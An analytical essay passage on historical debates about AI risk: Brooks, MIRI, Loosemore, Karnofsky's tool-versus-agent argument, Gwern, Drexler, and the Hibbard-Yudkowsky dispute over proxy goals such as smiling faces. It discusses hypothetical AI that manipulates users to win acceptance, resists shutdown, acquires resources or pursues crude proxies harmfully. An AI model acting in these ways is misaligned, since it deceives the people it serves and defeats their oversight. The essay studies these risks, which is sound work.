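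The underlying difficulty was what researchers call the symbol grounding problem, the question of how the symbols inside a machine get connected to the things they stand for. A database can contain the fact that cups hold liquid and still be no help in finding a cup on a cluttered table. Dmytry had thought a similar problem might be impossible to solve. Brooks treated it as an unsolved engineering problem, with little progress in decades and little commercial demand for a solution. That is why it mattered that nobody was seriously trying to connect Watson's kind of knowledge to a robot.

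Brooks expected faster computers to help only a little, citing flight as a comparison. People had built winged aircraft for more than a century before Russ Tedrake's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got one to land on a branch, as birds do all the time. Computing power helped, but the group also had to work out the mathematics of a stalling wing. Brooks argued that a malevolent AI would need a direct understanding of the world, hands or tools better than human ones, and enough insight into people to outwit them. He thought each of these was harder than landing on a branch, and expected the work to take "most likely, centuries". He predicted that, with spectacular luck, AI would have the intentionality of a lizard within the next 30 years.

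The requirement for hands is the weakest of the three. A machine needs them to overpower people physically, but software can place orders, move money or send instructions without them. Most of the costs in the robotics survey also come from hardware. A program that learns inside a computer can restart instantly from the same state, and a thousand copies can practice at once.

### MIRI's reply

MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, published in January 2015, also responded to the philosopher John Searle, who had reviewed Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Searle argued that a machine without consciousness has no real motives and therefore cannot set out to destroy anyone.

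MIRI replied that the danger did not depend on volition in this sense. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, chose moves that led to winning positions, whether or not it wanted to win. A person trapped on a giant board with a robotic knight controlled by Deep Blue would care about which outcomes the program tended to bring about, not about its inner life. MIRI also cited a case in which software did harm without malice or a physical body. In 2012, defective code at the trading firm Knight Capital made millions of automated trades and lost the firm $440 million in 45 minutes.

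The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom MIRI quotes, explained how a system could cause harm just by being competent. When a system optimizes a formula that covers only some of the variables in a situation, it will often push the others to extreme values. For example, if the table tennis robot's score counts good shots but leaves out wear on the arm, the robot isn't penalized for swinging hard enough to break itself.

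MIRI pointed to a tension in what Brooks's essay said about timing. Brooks cited a study of 95 predictions about human-level AI, in which experts had done no better than anyone else, and took it to show that nobody knew when such AI would arrive. Kaj Sotala, who co-wrote the study, commented that Brooks then confidently predicted it was very far away. MIRI compared his position to that of someone in 1850 who knew about the long history of failed flying machines and so had good reason for doubt, but not for saying that flight was centuries off.

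MIRI also did not claim that human-level AI was close. In a 2013 survey of the most cited AI researchers, the median estimates were a 10% chance by 2024, and a 50% chance by 2050, that machines could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Bostrom thought these estimates gave too little probability to later dates. MIRI argued for starting safety work early because making AI safe might take longer than making it capable. Even if general AI were 200 years away, that would be little reassurance if safe general AI were 250 years away.

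The reply deals well with volition, since a machine can plainly steer toward an outcome without consciousness or spite. It is much weaker on cost. Deep Blue worked in a closed game whose rules its programmers had supplied. MIRI conceded that a general version would need more efficient ways of choosing actions and would have to learn how each new environment works. Both had proved very expensive in robotics, and MIRI did not explain how to make them cheaper.

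### Loosemore on reinforcement learning as a whole mind

The AI researcher Richard Loosemore made this argument in *Is Global Reinforcement Learning (RL) a Fantasy?*, an essay from about 2016. Loosemore accepted that reinforcement learning works in small circuits with a clear reward and short sequences of action, but objected to "global" reinforcement learning, in which a single reward signal governs everything an intelligent system does. Loosemore thought that stories about dangerous AI relied on such systems and that nobody could build one.

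Part of the argument was historical. In behaviorist experiments of the 1930s, a rat that pressed a lever by chance got a food pellet and became more likely to press it again. Behaviorists hoped to explain all behavior this way, but by the 1960s most psychologists had given up on the idea. One reason was that rewards can come long after the behavior that earns them. A student endures years of poverty at college and then gets a good job, but has not tried college many times before and learned that it leads to one. To explain such cases, behaviorists kept adding machinery to the basic mechanism until the additions provided the whole explanation.

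Loosemore also argued that computing power would have to grow exponentially with the difficulty of the task. On the essay's half-joking scale, balancing a stick takes a hobbyist's circuit board and Go takes tens of thousands of processor cores. An artificial rat that could get by in the real world would take more than all the computers on Earth, cooking a meal would take a galactic cluster of them, and matching Winnie the Pooh would take every molecule in the universe.

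The exponential growth in learning time comes from blind guessing combined with a reward that arrives only at the end, and reinforcement learning does not require either one. Suppose a task consists of 20 yes-or-no choices and pays a reward only if all 20 are right. A learner that guesses blindly has about one chance in a million on each attempt. At a minute per attempt, it will need about two years on average, and with 30 choices it will need about two thousand. But if the learner can tell after each of the 20 choices whether it was right, it has to try at most 40 options.

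Loosemore's readers made much the same objection. One quoted the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who define reinforcement learning as a type of problem and count any method that solves it as a reinforcement learning method. Another wrote that the simplest approach is to predict the future reward of each action and take the action with the highest prediction, and that the predictor can be as sophisticated as people can make it. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, for example, ruled out most possible moves almost at once and examined only a few.

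Loosemore answered that this was the extra machinery again, and that it makes little sense to use a predictor clever enough to handle real situations just to maximize a single number. He also argued that such a system would not be dangerous in the way people feared, because a crude reward maximizer might tamper with its own sensors but could never become intelligent. A system that took account of rewards "in a flexible and subtle way" might become intelligent, he argued, but its designers could easily give it checks against tampering.

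That is a real dilemma for the worried side, although Loosemore overstated how much they relied on reinforcement learning. One reader looked through MIRI's research agenda and the index of *Superintelligence* and found reinforcement learning mentioned only as one possible component of an AI. Muehlhauser and Helm had explicitly set it aside in 2012. The dilemma's weak point is the claim that checks would be easy to add. Loosemore's analogy for this was that a teenager may redefine "the trash" as the contents of one small wastebasket, but anyone with sense eventually sees that this kind of trick isn't worthwhile.

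### Which of these claims events could refute

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) proposed breaking AI predictions into parts before judging them. The engineers' argument needs to be broken down the same way because it mixes measurements, forecasts and definitions.

The claims in the robotics survey are the easiest to test, because researchers can count how many real trials a robot needs and check whether a policy trained in simulation works on a physical robot. If a robot learned a difficult, unstable task entirely in simulation and then performed it in the laboratory, that would show that one of the main obstacles had been overcome.

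Brooks's forecast of a lizard's intentionality by about 2044 is harder to score, since there is no agreed measure of what a lizard intends. The claim that deep learning provides no intent has the same problem if intent means an inner state, but it can be tested if intent means behavior, such as trying another way to get a result when the first one fails. Brooks later made more definite forecasts, dated January 1, 2018, and reviewed them in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026). Brooks predicted that an AI system with an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse would come no earlier than 2030, and explained in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that "ongoing existence" means that no day is a repeat of another. A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog would come no earlier than 2048, and one that understands people as a six-year-old does would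 come no earlier than 2050.

A single early success would refute any of these, but people would still have to agree that it was a success. Brooks has already met this problem with driverless taxis, because remote staff stand by to tell the cars what to do in confusing situations.

Loosemore's claim about scale is the boldest testable one, because a robot that learned to cook through reinforcement learning in one data center would contradict it by a huge margin. Loosemore could still credit the robot's other machinery, so a fair test would compare the same system with and without the reward training to see how much competence disappears. The claim that safety checks would be easy is also testable. It would be contradicted if capable agents kept gaming their scores while their designers were trying hard to stop them.

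## The argument that AI would remain a tool

Brooks doubted that machines would become competent enough to be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky was willing to suppose they would, but saw no reason they had to do more than give advice. He was co-executive director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that people kept asking to assess the Singularity Institute (now MIRI). In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), he declined to recommend the institute, partly because it seemed to neglect the difference between a tool and an agent.

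### One calculation with two endings

By Karnofsky's definitions, a tool and an agent both use the data they have to calculate which action would most increase some quantity. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool shows it to a person, along with its predicted consequences and other actions that scored well.

Karnofsky's main example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore the advice. Google Maps isn't designed to maximize anything that depends on the driver's obedience, so tricking the driver would serve no purpose. IBM's Watson spoke its answers aloud on *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily have listed its top candidates with a score beside each. Karnofsky thought practically all software could run this way, and he concluded that a tool should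 be the "default picture" of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with abilities at least as broad as a person's.

He had already sketched the idea in code in an email exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute. The code in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) amounts to this:

```
goal = whatever the user asks for
for each action on a fixed list:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
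    score = how well the outcome meets the goal
report the action with the best score
```

If a user wants the fastest way to the airport, and the program predicts 35 minutes by highway and 42 through town, it reports the highway. A programmer could turn this program into an agent just by changing "report" to "carry out" in the last line. The earlier lines contain all the intelligence. Karnofsky thought only the prediction function had to exceed what people and computers could do at the time.

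The institute had discussed "oracle" AIs that only answer questions, but Karnofsky complained that it pictured them as agents, either trapped in a box or carefully built to want to be helpful. The tool he had in mind would have no wants at all, however much it knew.

Karnofsky told Tallinn that such a tool would be enormously dangerous, because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted, including control of the world. The remedy for that danger was to keep the tool away from bad users, and a theory of machine goals would be little help.

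### Etzioni's calculator

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, made a similar case to the public in December 2014, after Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking had warned about AI. In *Time to Talk Intelligently About AI* (Etzioni, 2014), he wrote that the popular fear "equates intelligence with autonomy." He compared expecting an AI to pursue its own purposes to expecting a calculator to make its own calculations. Watson, he wrote, had "zero autonomy" and no desire to play *Wheel of Fortune* next. He noted that some programs, such as viruses and cyber-weapons, did act on their own but were not intelligent.

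Etzioni also thought that AI had a very long way to go. *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (UW CSE, 2014), a post by his department at the University of Washington, quotes his remark that programs at the time could not pass fourth-grade science tests. He considered "full artificial intelligence" within 25 years far less likely than an asteroid wiping out humanity. In a 2017 lecture, he called even AlphaGo a fancy calculator, intelligent in a narrow sense but not autonomous.

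Etzioni's distinction between intelligence and autonomy fairly described the software of the time. It also answers the fear that a chess program will spontaneously develop plans of its own. But it does not show that intelligence and autonomy are hard to combine, and his example of computer viruses weakens his argument. People built viruses to act without supervision because that was useful, and they would have had good reason to make them more intelligent too.

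### Three claims inside the argument

The tool argument combines three claims: that AI can be very useful without acting, that it will act only if somebody deliberately adds that ability, and that nobody will need to add it. Google Maps is good evidence for the first claim. Karnofsky's code supports the second, at least for a program that people write line by line. Neither example is evidence of whether people would choose to add the ability to act.

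Karnofsky expected sensible people not to turn AI tools into agents. In May 2011, he wrote to Tallinn that Google Maps doesn't drive your car unless you manage to connect the two, which he called "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person." At the time, Google was already testing self-driving cars on public roads.

Tallinn mostly argued that the step from tool to agent was small. He wrote that somebody could cause a disaster by connecting a trivial "master" program to the predictor. His example was a loop that repeatedly queries the predictor for which data packets to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, and presumably sends them. When he asked whether such an extension would be easy to write, Karnofsky answered, "Probably though not definitely." A program that could only send packets might accomplish less than a well-funded person could.

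Tallinn also predicted that groups with competing systems would be under strong pressure to cut the time each system spent waiting for a human. Karnofsky agreed about the pressure but thought it hardly mattered, since the first reckless owner would probably win anyway. His 2012 post considers a race for power between AI developers. He argued that anyone who released an agent to win it would be ignoring ordinary caution and would not bother with the institute's safety theories either. That is a reasonable point about whom to fund, but in making it he concedes that people might well build agents.

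A more technical disagreement turned out to matter as much. Karnofsky doubted that a general intelligence could come from trial and error, because the learner would need a perfect simulation of the whole world to practice in. He noted that most superhuman programs had come from people working out the right algorithm and running it on fast hardware. People who write an algorithm can see where the calculation ends and the action begins, and leave the action out, but a program produced by training may have no separate action step in its code to remove.

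### Yudkowsky and Armstrong on the word "report"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had co-founded the institute, replied in 2012 that most software acts without a person's approval. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People think of software as making suggestions because they mainly notice the small part that they interact with. Yudkowsky added that tool AI had not been the obvious answer for AI pioneers such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, so the institute could hardly be blamed for not discussing it.

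Yudkowsky also thought that Karnofsky's code hid most of the difficulty. No program can try every possible action, so a real planner takes shortcuts, and its advice depends on those shortcuts as well as on the goal. The planner also has to explain its advice to its users. Deep Blue's only explanation for a pawn move would be a search tree with billions of positions. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, its users may have no way to check the prediction and would have to trust it or discard it.

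Stuart Armstrong, who studied AI predictions with Sotala, took this further in *Tools versus agents*. A very intelligent tool's plan would list steps such as funding a certain laboratory, emailing a certain politician or typing a certain series of commands, without pointing out the worst consequence. The user would depend on a summary to learn the plan's purpose, so the program would need a standard for good summaries. If the standard is that people will later agree that the summary was good, the program could meet it by changing people so that they agree. Armstrong argued that writing a safe standard would mean solving nearly all of the original problem.

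Whether the tool has any reason to mislead depends on what exactly it scores. Let $V(a)$ be the value of the outcome if the user follows plan $a$, and let $p(a)$ be the probability that the user follows it. A program could rank its plans in either of two ways:

$$\text{by } V(a) \qquad\text{or by}\qquad p(a)\,V(a)$$

Suppose one plan is worth 100 but only 30% of users would accept it, and another is worth 60 and 90% would accept it. The first plan ranks higher by worth alone ($V$), but the second ranks higher by acceptance rate times worth ($p \times V$), with a score of 54 against 30. Under $p \times V$, a more seductive description that doubles the first plan's acceptance rate raises its score as much as doubling the plan's quality would.

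Karnofsky was right that his code contains no incentive to deceive, because it ranks by $V$. Armstrong's worst cases assume the other ranking. One of Armstrong's readers objected at the time that a tool only reports which plans would score highest and does not try to make them succeed. But this protection comes from the scoring formula, not from the tool's inability to act. A system that can only display text is a tool by Karnofsky's definition, yet if its designers train it on whether people accept the text, it has an incentive to manipulate those people.

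### Gwern's case for agents

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, gives the fullest case that people would choose agents. It argues that agents are better at making money and at learning.

The economic half rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts come to take most of the time. Suppose a program needs nine minutes to prepare a decision and a person needs one minute to approve it. If the program becomes a hundred times faster, it takes about five seconds, but the whole process still takes about 65. The person now accounts for 92% of the time, and no further improvement to the program can bring the total below a minute. In high-frequency trading, a firm cannot compete with a delay like that. Gwern thinks the Knight Capital disaster was unsurprising for this reason,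 because the firm could not have stayed profitable with many people in the loop to catch the error.

People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", a human and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, the humans mostly picked from the program's suggestions. By about 2007, according to Gwern, teams were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Advice was also only a substitute for what customers wanted. A person who asks Google Maps for a route wants to reach the destination and would rather not drive there.

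The other half of the argument is that a system learns better if it can choose its actions. A robot arm trained on a fixed record of random movements may never encounter a successful grip, but an arm that tries its best guess and adjusts can gradually learn to grip. AlphaGo learned to play at a professional level by predicting human moves and became superhuman by playing against itself. Gwern also offers a short proof that agents can't be worse than tools. An agent can always decline to act, so with enough experience it should at least match a tool.

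Gwern's argument that agents will be more intelligent than tools is weaker than the economic argument, which holds even if the two are equally intelligent. Many of the actions on Gwern's list take place inside the computer, such as choosing which part of an image to examine or which examples to train on. A system can do all of that and still be a tool that only prints a route for someone to follow. Language models later learned a great deal by predicting text that people had written, without trying anything out in the world.

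Text prediction also weakened the argument that AI would remain a tool. Gwern had thought the possibility of a tool containing something like an agent was mostly theoretical until GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, proved good at imitating agents after training only to predict text. Karnofsky had pictured a predictor that would need new code before it could act. But a language model that can continue a story about a person booking a flight already has some ability to choose the next step, and the missing part is a connection to the booking site.

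### Karnofsky changes his mind

In September 2016, Karnofsky announced in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he now took the risk seriously. Much of what had changed was his view of what AI experts thought. In 2012 he had assumed that they ignored the institute because they had a strong argument against it, which he guessed was the difference between tools and agents. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people in the field, he found that most were uninterested or afraid of looking unserious. Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, his longer account, says that he saw no AI researcher use an argument like his against Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Etzioni's article had come close to doing so.

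The technical reasons are brief but central to the 2012 argument. Reinforcement learning, he wrote, might make it "much easier and faster" to build an effective agent than an effective tool. He had also expected that people could generally see how a program reached its answers, but deep learning seemed to make this extremely hard. In 2012 he had considered both developments possible but unlikely. He still believed that the tool approach had potential, but now saw a greater risk that it would prove infeasible.

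### Drexler's services

Three years later, K. Eric Drexler, an engineer at Bostrom's institute, gave the strongest restatement of the tool view. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposed that advanced AI would take the form of "comprehensive AI services", with separate systems to translate, design spacecraft, plan, and do the research needed to build new services. Together they could do anything a single general agent could, without anyone having to put all those abilities into one machine with one goal.

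Drexler denied that anybody needed a general agent with open-ended goals of its own, but he accepted that some AI would need to act. Some of his services are agents, such as self-driving cars, though each has a limited job and none has to learn alone. If a thousand cars send their experience to one training center, they collect in an hour what a single car would collect in a thousand hours, and engineers can test the next version before releasing it.

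Drexler also answered the argument from speed. A missile defense system may have to respond faster than any person can, but the decision to go to war doesn't have to be made that fast. Machines could handle fast tactical work while people chose among excellent strategic options at their own pace, so he thought competition gave surprisingly little reason to hand over strategy. This is a better reply to Gwern than anything in Karnofsky's post, although it assumes that people will have time to deliberate. Drexler also distinguished between judging advice by its results and judging it by whether people accept it, the same distinction as in the two rankings above, and warned that competition might favor seductive advice.

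The report acknowledges that good services would make dangerous agents easier to build, that combinations of services might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it, and that people might deliberately build something like a "money-maximizer".

OpenAI published its GPT-2 language model a month after Drexler's report. In *"Reframing Superintelligence" + LLMs + 4 years* (Drexler, 2023), he wrote that he had expected specialized systems, but a single language model could translate, summarize, write code and answer medical questions. He judged that this "significantly (but not decisively)" undercut his argument that one general agent would be more complicated than many services. General agents might be easier to build than he had thought, and he now considered it likely that somebody would build them. He still knew of no persuasive argument that they were more valuable or safer.

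### From advisers to agents

The first widely used chatbots were tools in Karnofsky's sense. OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in November 2022, wrote replies and left people to decide what to do with them. About four months later, on March 30, 2023, the developer Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT, a free program that ran OpenAI's models in a loop. The user typed a goal, the model proposed a step such as a web search or a change to a file, and the program carried it out and returned the result to the model, which then proposed another step. This was the "master" program that Tallinn had described twelve years earlier, and one developer could write it without training a new model.

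By default, Auto-GPT asked the user to approve each step, but the user could also approve several steps at once or switch to a continuous mode that did not ask. Users could therefore set the same program to work as either a tool or an agent, in Karnofsky's sense.

In April 2023, *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, a retrospective post on the dispute, credited Karnofsky with more or less foreseeing generative AI. It concluded that Gwern was winning in the end, because people were turning these systems into agents as fast as they could for the economic value. The early agent wrappers were unreliable, and agents could finish long tasks only after further training.

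By 2025, agents were a consumer product. In January, OpenAI released Operator to subscribers on its most expensive plan. Operator uses a web browser on a customer's behalf. In July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which was also open to subscribers who paid $20 a month.

The claim that nobody would need to add action was wrong. Within months of ChatGPT's release, a developer had added the ability to act, and two years later OpenAI was selling it to ordinary customers. Drexler's version of the argument has held up better, since an agent that buys groceries does a limited job for a particular person. But that agent uses a general model that can also write the shopping list, argue with the store and plan a vacation, which is much closer to a single general agent than he expected in 2019.

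The claim that AI can be useful without acting has held up well. People still use the same models to translate letters and explain test results, and no action follows unless the reader takes one. Somebody still has to connect a model to an email account or a bank before it can send a message or spend money. Karnofsky had suggested extending that permission safely by letting the system skip a particular kind of human review only after experience had shown that the step worked as intended.

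In practice, people make that choice one account at a time, often for convenience, and they tend to check less as they get used to good results. Gwern gives the example of drivers who follow GPS directions without looking at the road signs. People also give approval before they know exactly what the agent will do. A user who connects an email account, for example, allows the agent to send messages the user hasn't read.

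## The dispute over whether a capable machine would follow a crude target

Some critics expected a very capable machine to act on what its designers had meant, not on a crude target, even if people gave it control of factories and bank accounts. The argument began in 2006 over a proposal Bill Hibbard had made five years earlier, and it was still going on twenty years later.

### Smiling faces

In a 2001 journal article, Hibbard proposed building intelligent machines that would love people. Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognize happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the finished recognizer into more complex machines as their source of reward, so that those machines would learn to do whatever made people happier. The reward would therefore depend on a proxy, the outward expression of happiness, and on a detector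 that stopped learning before the powerful machines existed.

Eliezer Yudkowsky criticized the idea in a book chapter he circulated in draft in 2006. He asked whether a network trained to recognize smiling human faces would put a tiny smiley face in the same class. If it did, a superintelligent machine with that network built in might fill the galaxy with molecule-sized smileys. Its designers would get no warning, because while the machine was weak it could get smiles only by pleasing people, so it would seem to work. Once it became more powerful, it could manufacture whatever the network scored highest.

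In *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), an email to several discussion lists, Hibbard objected that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recognizer more accurate than a human, which tiny smileys would not fool. He restated the objection in *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), in the form that later critics repeated. Yudkowsky's story, he argued, assumed a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley from a human face.

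Those two assumptions are compatible in the 2001 design because they describe different parts of the machine. The planner is superintelligent, while the recognizer is limited to what simpler machines had learned when the engineers froze it. But Hibbard had already abandoned that design. His 2004 version had two learning processes that both kept running. One learned to recognize people and their happiness, and was rewarded when people agreed with it. The other learned how to behave, and was rewarded for the happiness the first detected. Yudkowsky answered that this only changed the target, since a machine rewarded for agreement could make tiny speakers that play "Yes! Good job!"

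In an email later that month, Hibbard suggested more rules. The machine should count a dead person as maximally unhappy, so that it had no reason to kill miserable people. It should average happiness over the population, so that it gained nothing by changing the number of people. Yudkowsky compared this to rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*. Each rule closes a loophole, but Hibbard could write it only because he had already thought of that loophole.

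### Telling things apart and sorting them

Yudkowsky's main reply was that Hibbard had confused the ability to tell pictures apart with the ability to classify them as the programmer intended. Any program can tell a picture of a smiley from a picture of a face, because the pixels differ. But to sort pictures into "smile" and "not smile", it also needs a rule, and the pixels don't identify which rule its programmer had in mind.

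*Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky's 2008 essay on the dispute, illustrates this with a story about the US Army that he could never trace to a source. In the story, researchers trained a network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest, and it sorted 100 new photographs correctly. It did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognize the weather.

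The essay also counts the possible rules. A black-and-white image with $p$ pixels can take $2^p$ forms, so the number of ways to sort all of those forms into two classes is

$$2^{2^p}$$

A black-and-white image of three pixels has eight possible forms, and there are 256 ways to sort them into two classes. If a programmer labels five of the eight, three remain unlabeled, and eight different rules still fit every label. Yudkowsky's example is an image 256 pixels on a side, for which any realistic number of labels would still leave a vast number of rules that fit. The rule a network learns therefore depends on both its examples and how it learns, including whether it favors simple rules.

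Hibbard accepted that "classify in the same way humans do" was better wording than his own, but he thought machines could learn to do it. People agree about most classifications. Nearly everyone would agree, for example, that a molecular smiley is not a human being. A machine rewarded for agreeing with people would learn to agree as well. This is a good answer to the counting argument, which would otherwise imply that no machine could learn to sort photographs. It is a weaker answer for things people have never had to classify, and a superintelligent machine could presumably make many of those.

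*Magical Categories* ends with a problem that better recognition would not solve. If the recognizer accepted exactly the faces that Hibbard would call smiling, a powerful enough machine could still wire people's faces into permanent smiles. Unlike the molecular smileys, which come from a faulty detector, the wired faces come from a faulty proxy, so even a perfect smile detector would accept them.

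### The nanny with a dopamine drip

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, extended Hibbard's objection to a family of similar stories. The title refers to a scenario from the psychologist Gary Marcus, in which a computer programmed to maximize human pleasure puts everyone on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with reward. Luke Muehlhauser imagined a machine that rewires people to be happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore remarked that these writers called such machines superintelligent, even though most of us would question the sanity of a person who proposed the same thing.

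Loosemore traced the stories to one kind of design, an imagined machine that stores its knowledge as symbols with clear meanings and combines them by logic into statements about the world. Its goal is also such a statement, and it chooses the plan with the highest expected score. Loosemore counted "precisely zero" systems of this kind that worked at anything near a human level.

Human minds, however, were working examples of a different design. In Loosemore's account, a human mind consists of many small elements that adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. A machine built like that would connect "make people happy" with everything else it knew about people, including their dislike of needles and restraints, and no single line of code could override all of those connections.

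Loosemore's other main argument was that an intelligent machine would know its reasoning is fallible, because its symbols fit the world loosely, its probabilities contain mistakes, and it has to cut its searches short. Its programmers' protests against the drip would be strong evidence that its reasoning had gone wrong, so the story works only if the machine replies, "I don't care." Loosemore called the assumption behind that reply the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility." He argued that no coherent intelligence could accept it, and that a machine built on it would notice the contradiction and redesign itself around many weak constraints. He also argued that a machine so confused about pleasure would be equally confused about electricity and weapons, and so would never have become powerful.

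Loosemore was right to doubt that a hand-written logic engine was a good guide to future AI. The systems that later became capable were neural networks, which are much closer to the alternative in his paper. But in his argument about error, he treats doubt about facts as doubt about goals. *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a reply on LessWrong, explains that Yudkowsky expected the machine to listen to the protest, understand it and update its beliefs. The machine "just won't care", because nobody programmed it to want what its programmers want.

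A small calculation shows when the protest would matter. Suppose the drip produces 100 units of measured pleasure and ordinary help produces 60. If the machine's score is measured pleasure, the drip wins by 40 however certain the machine becomes that its programmers hate the plan. Now suppose the score depends on what people want, and let $c$ be the machine's confidence that they want as much pleasure as possible. If the drip is worth 100 when that is true and −1,000 when it is false, its expected value is

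$$V(\text{drip}) = 100c - 1000(1-c)$$

At 99% confidence the drip is worth 89, so the machine goes ahead. If the protest lowers its confidence below about 96%, the drip is worth less than 60 and the machine returns to ordinary help. So Loosemore's self-correction works in a machine that treats its goal as uncertain, like Daniel Dewey's value learner, but intelligence alone doesn't guarantee it.

Another LessWrong commenter compared the fixed score to faulty arithmetic. If a programmer forces an otherwise intelligent machine to do all its sums with a buggy routine, the machine will also use that routine to check them.

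Loosemore proposed giving the machine separate code to compare its plans with what the programmers said they intended. Yudkowsky had called such code "an extremely good idea", but warned that a machine told to maximize its programmers' satisfaction might do so by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asked why a machine ordered to consult people before acting would rewire their brains without consulting them first. His objection to Yudkowsky's example is fair, because an order to consult people first is different from a goal of maximizing their satisfaction.

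In the online discussion of the paper, Loosemore described how the check might work. The machine would assess whether a plan gave people a choice or forced something on them, and it would survey people before forcing anything. A critic replied that engineers would still have to find the concept of force inside whatever the machine had learned, and make sure it covered psychological manipulation. Loosemore expected the concept to cover manipulation automatically, because manipulation involves deception and harm. This was a prediction about how machines form concepts, and nobody could test it on a capable system in 2014.

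### Unspoken conditions

Alexander Kruel, who posted on LessWrong as XiXiDu, made a similar argument from ordinary software, partly by setting out objections others might raise. Google Maps can direct a driver to McDonald's without deeply understanding what the driver wants. Practical goals also come with unstated conditions. A machine told to make more paperclips, for example, would be useless if it melted down its own power supply for wire. Kruel asked why a machine that could work out so much else would fail to work out what "make people happy" meant. He also doubted that a machine could act effectively on a goal too vague to distinguish success from failure.

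Kaj Sotala answered that a machine's programming is not a message for the machine to interpret. Sotala compared it to hunger, which people feel without first working out why it evolved, and learning why does not change their appetite. Kruel thought a person trying to live by God's law was a better comparison. Each comparison fits a different case, since a built-in reward formula works like hunger, whereas a written request to a machine that already tries to carry out requests is more like God's law.

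Kruel's point about unspoken conditions also applies to commercial development. A company that tests its machines will notice the melted power supply and fix the problem, and over time its products will respect many conditions that nobody wrote down. But testing can enforce only the conditions that a machine breaks during tests. Yudkowsky's smiling-face machine behaves well until it is strong enough to get smiles in some other way, so it would pass ordinary tests.

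People working on optimization saw a milder version of the problem long before programs had anything like common sense. George Dantzig, one of the founders of the field, once used a computer to design himself a weight-loss diet, and it called for 500 gallons of vinegar. The answer did no harm because a person could read it and see that it was absurd. Kruel and Loosemore could fairly reply that Dantzig's program lacked the intelligence to notice the absurdity.

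### Why a machine might understand and carry on

Kruel also thought a machine would have a drive to survive or gather resources only if somebody built it in. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had argued instead that, without special precautions, almost any goal would lead a machine to resist shutdown, copy itself onto other computers and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Bostrom, whose instrumental convergence thesis rests on the same idea, thought the word "drive" suggested an urge. For example, people file tax returns to avoid trouble later, but nobody would say they have a drive to file them.

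That thesis includes the claim that an agent has a reason to keep its present goal, which bears on Loosemore's prediction that a machine would redesign itself. Bostrom lists exceptions, such as an agent that might adopt a new goal to make its promises believable or drop part of a complicated goal to save memory. Learning that its designers had meant something else would give an agent a reason to change only if it already had some stake in what they wanted.

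Part of the disagreement was about the word "intelligence". Bostrom uses it for skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who does not care about pain he will feel on any future Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner. Loosemore objected to technical definitions like this, and in everyday speech few people would call a mind with no sense of proportion intelligent. But the danger comes from the planning, so it is the same whichever definition is used.

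MIRI's research agenda cited Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* for the claim that a machine able to work out its intended goal might still not pursue it. The agenda's example is that natural selection "intended" the pleasure of sex to lead to reproduction, but people who learn this do not start to find contraceptives abhorrent. The analogy fits training by a crude score well, but it is weaker as a forecast because human trainers, unlike natural selection, can explain what they intend and make corrections along the way.

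Rob Bensinger of MIRI added that engineers have to choose a machine's goal while the machine is still too simple to understand them. They cannot tell it to become friendly once it is clever enough to know what "friendly" means, because they would have to write that instruction in terms the simple machine could already use. By the time it understands them, it is acting on whatever they managed to write. This is a strong reply to Hibbard and Loosemore, provided that the machine is given its goal before it can understand what the engineers mean.

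### What language models changed

Language models reversed that order. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. By predicting text, the model had learned a great deal about what people mean and value before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions. In October 2023, Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that this should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic.

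Their early warnings had featured machines without common sense. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, an essay by Yudkowsky, describes an imaginary "Outcome Pump" that brings about whatever future its user specifies. A user whose mother is trapped in a burning building asks for her to be farther from the building's center, and the device hurls her out. The device has a button for users who regret a wish, but a burning beam can crush them before they can press it. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of MIRI used the example of the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*, which floods the room after Mickey Mouse tells it to fill a cauldron. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go.

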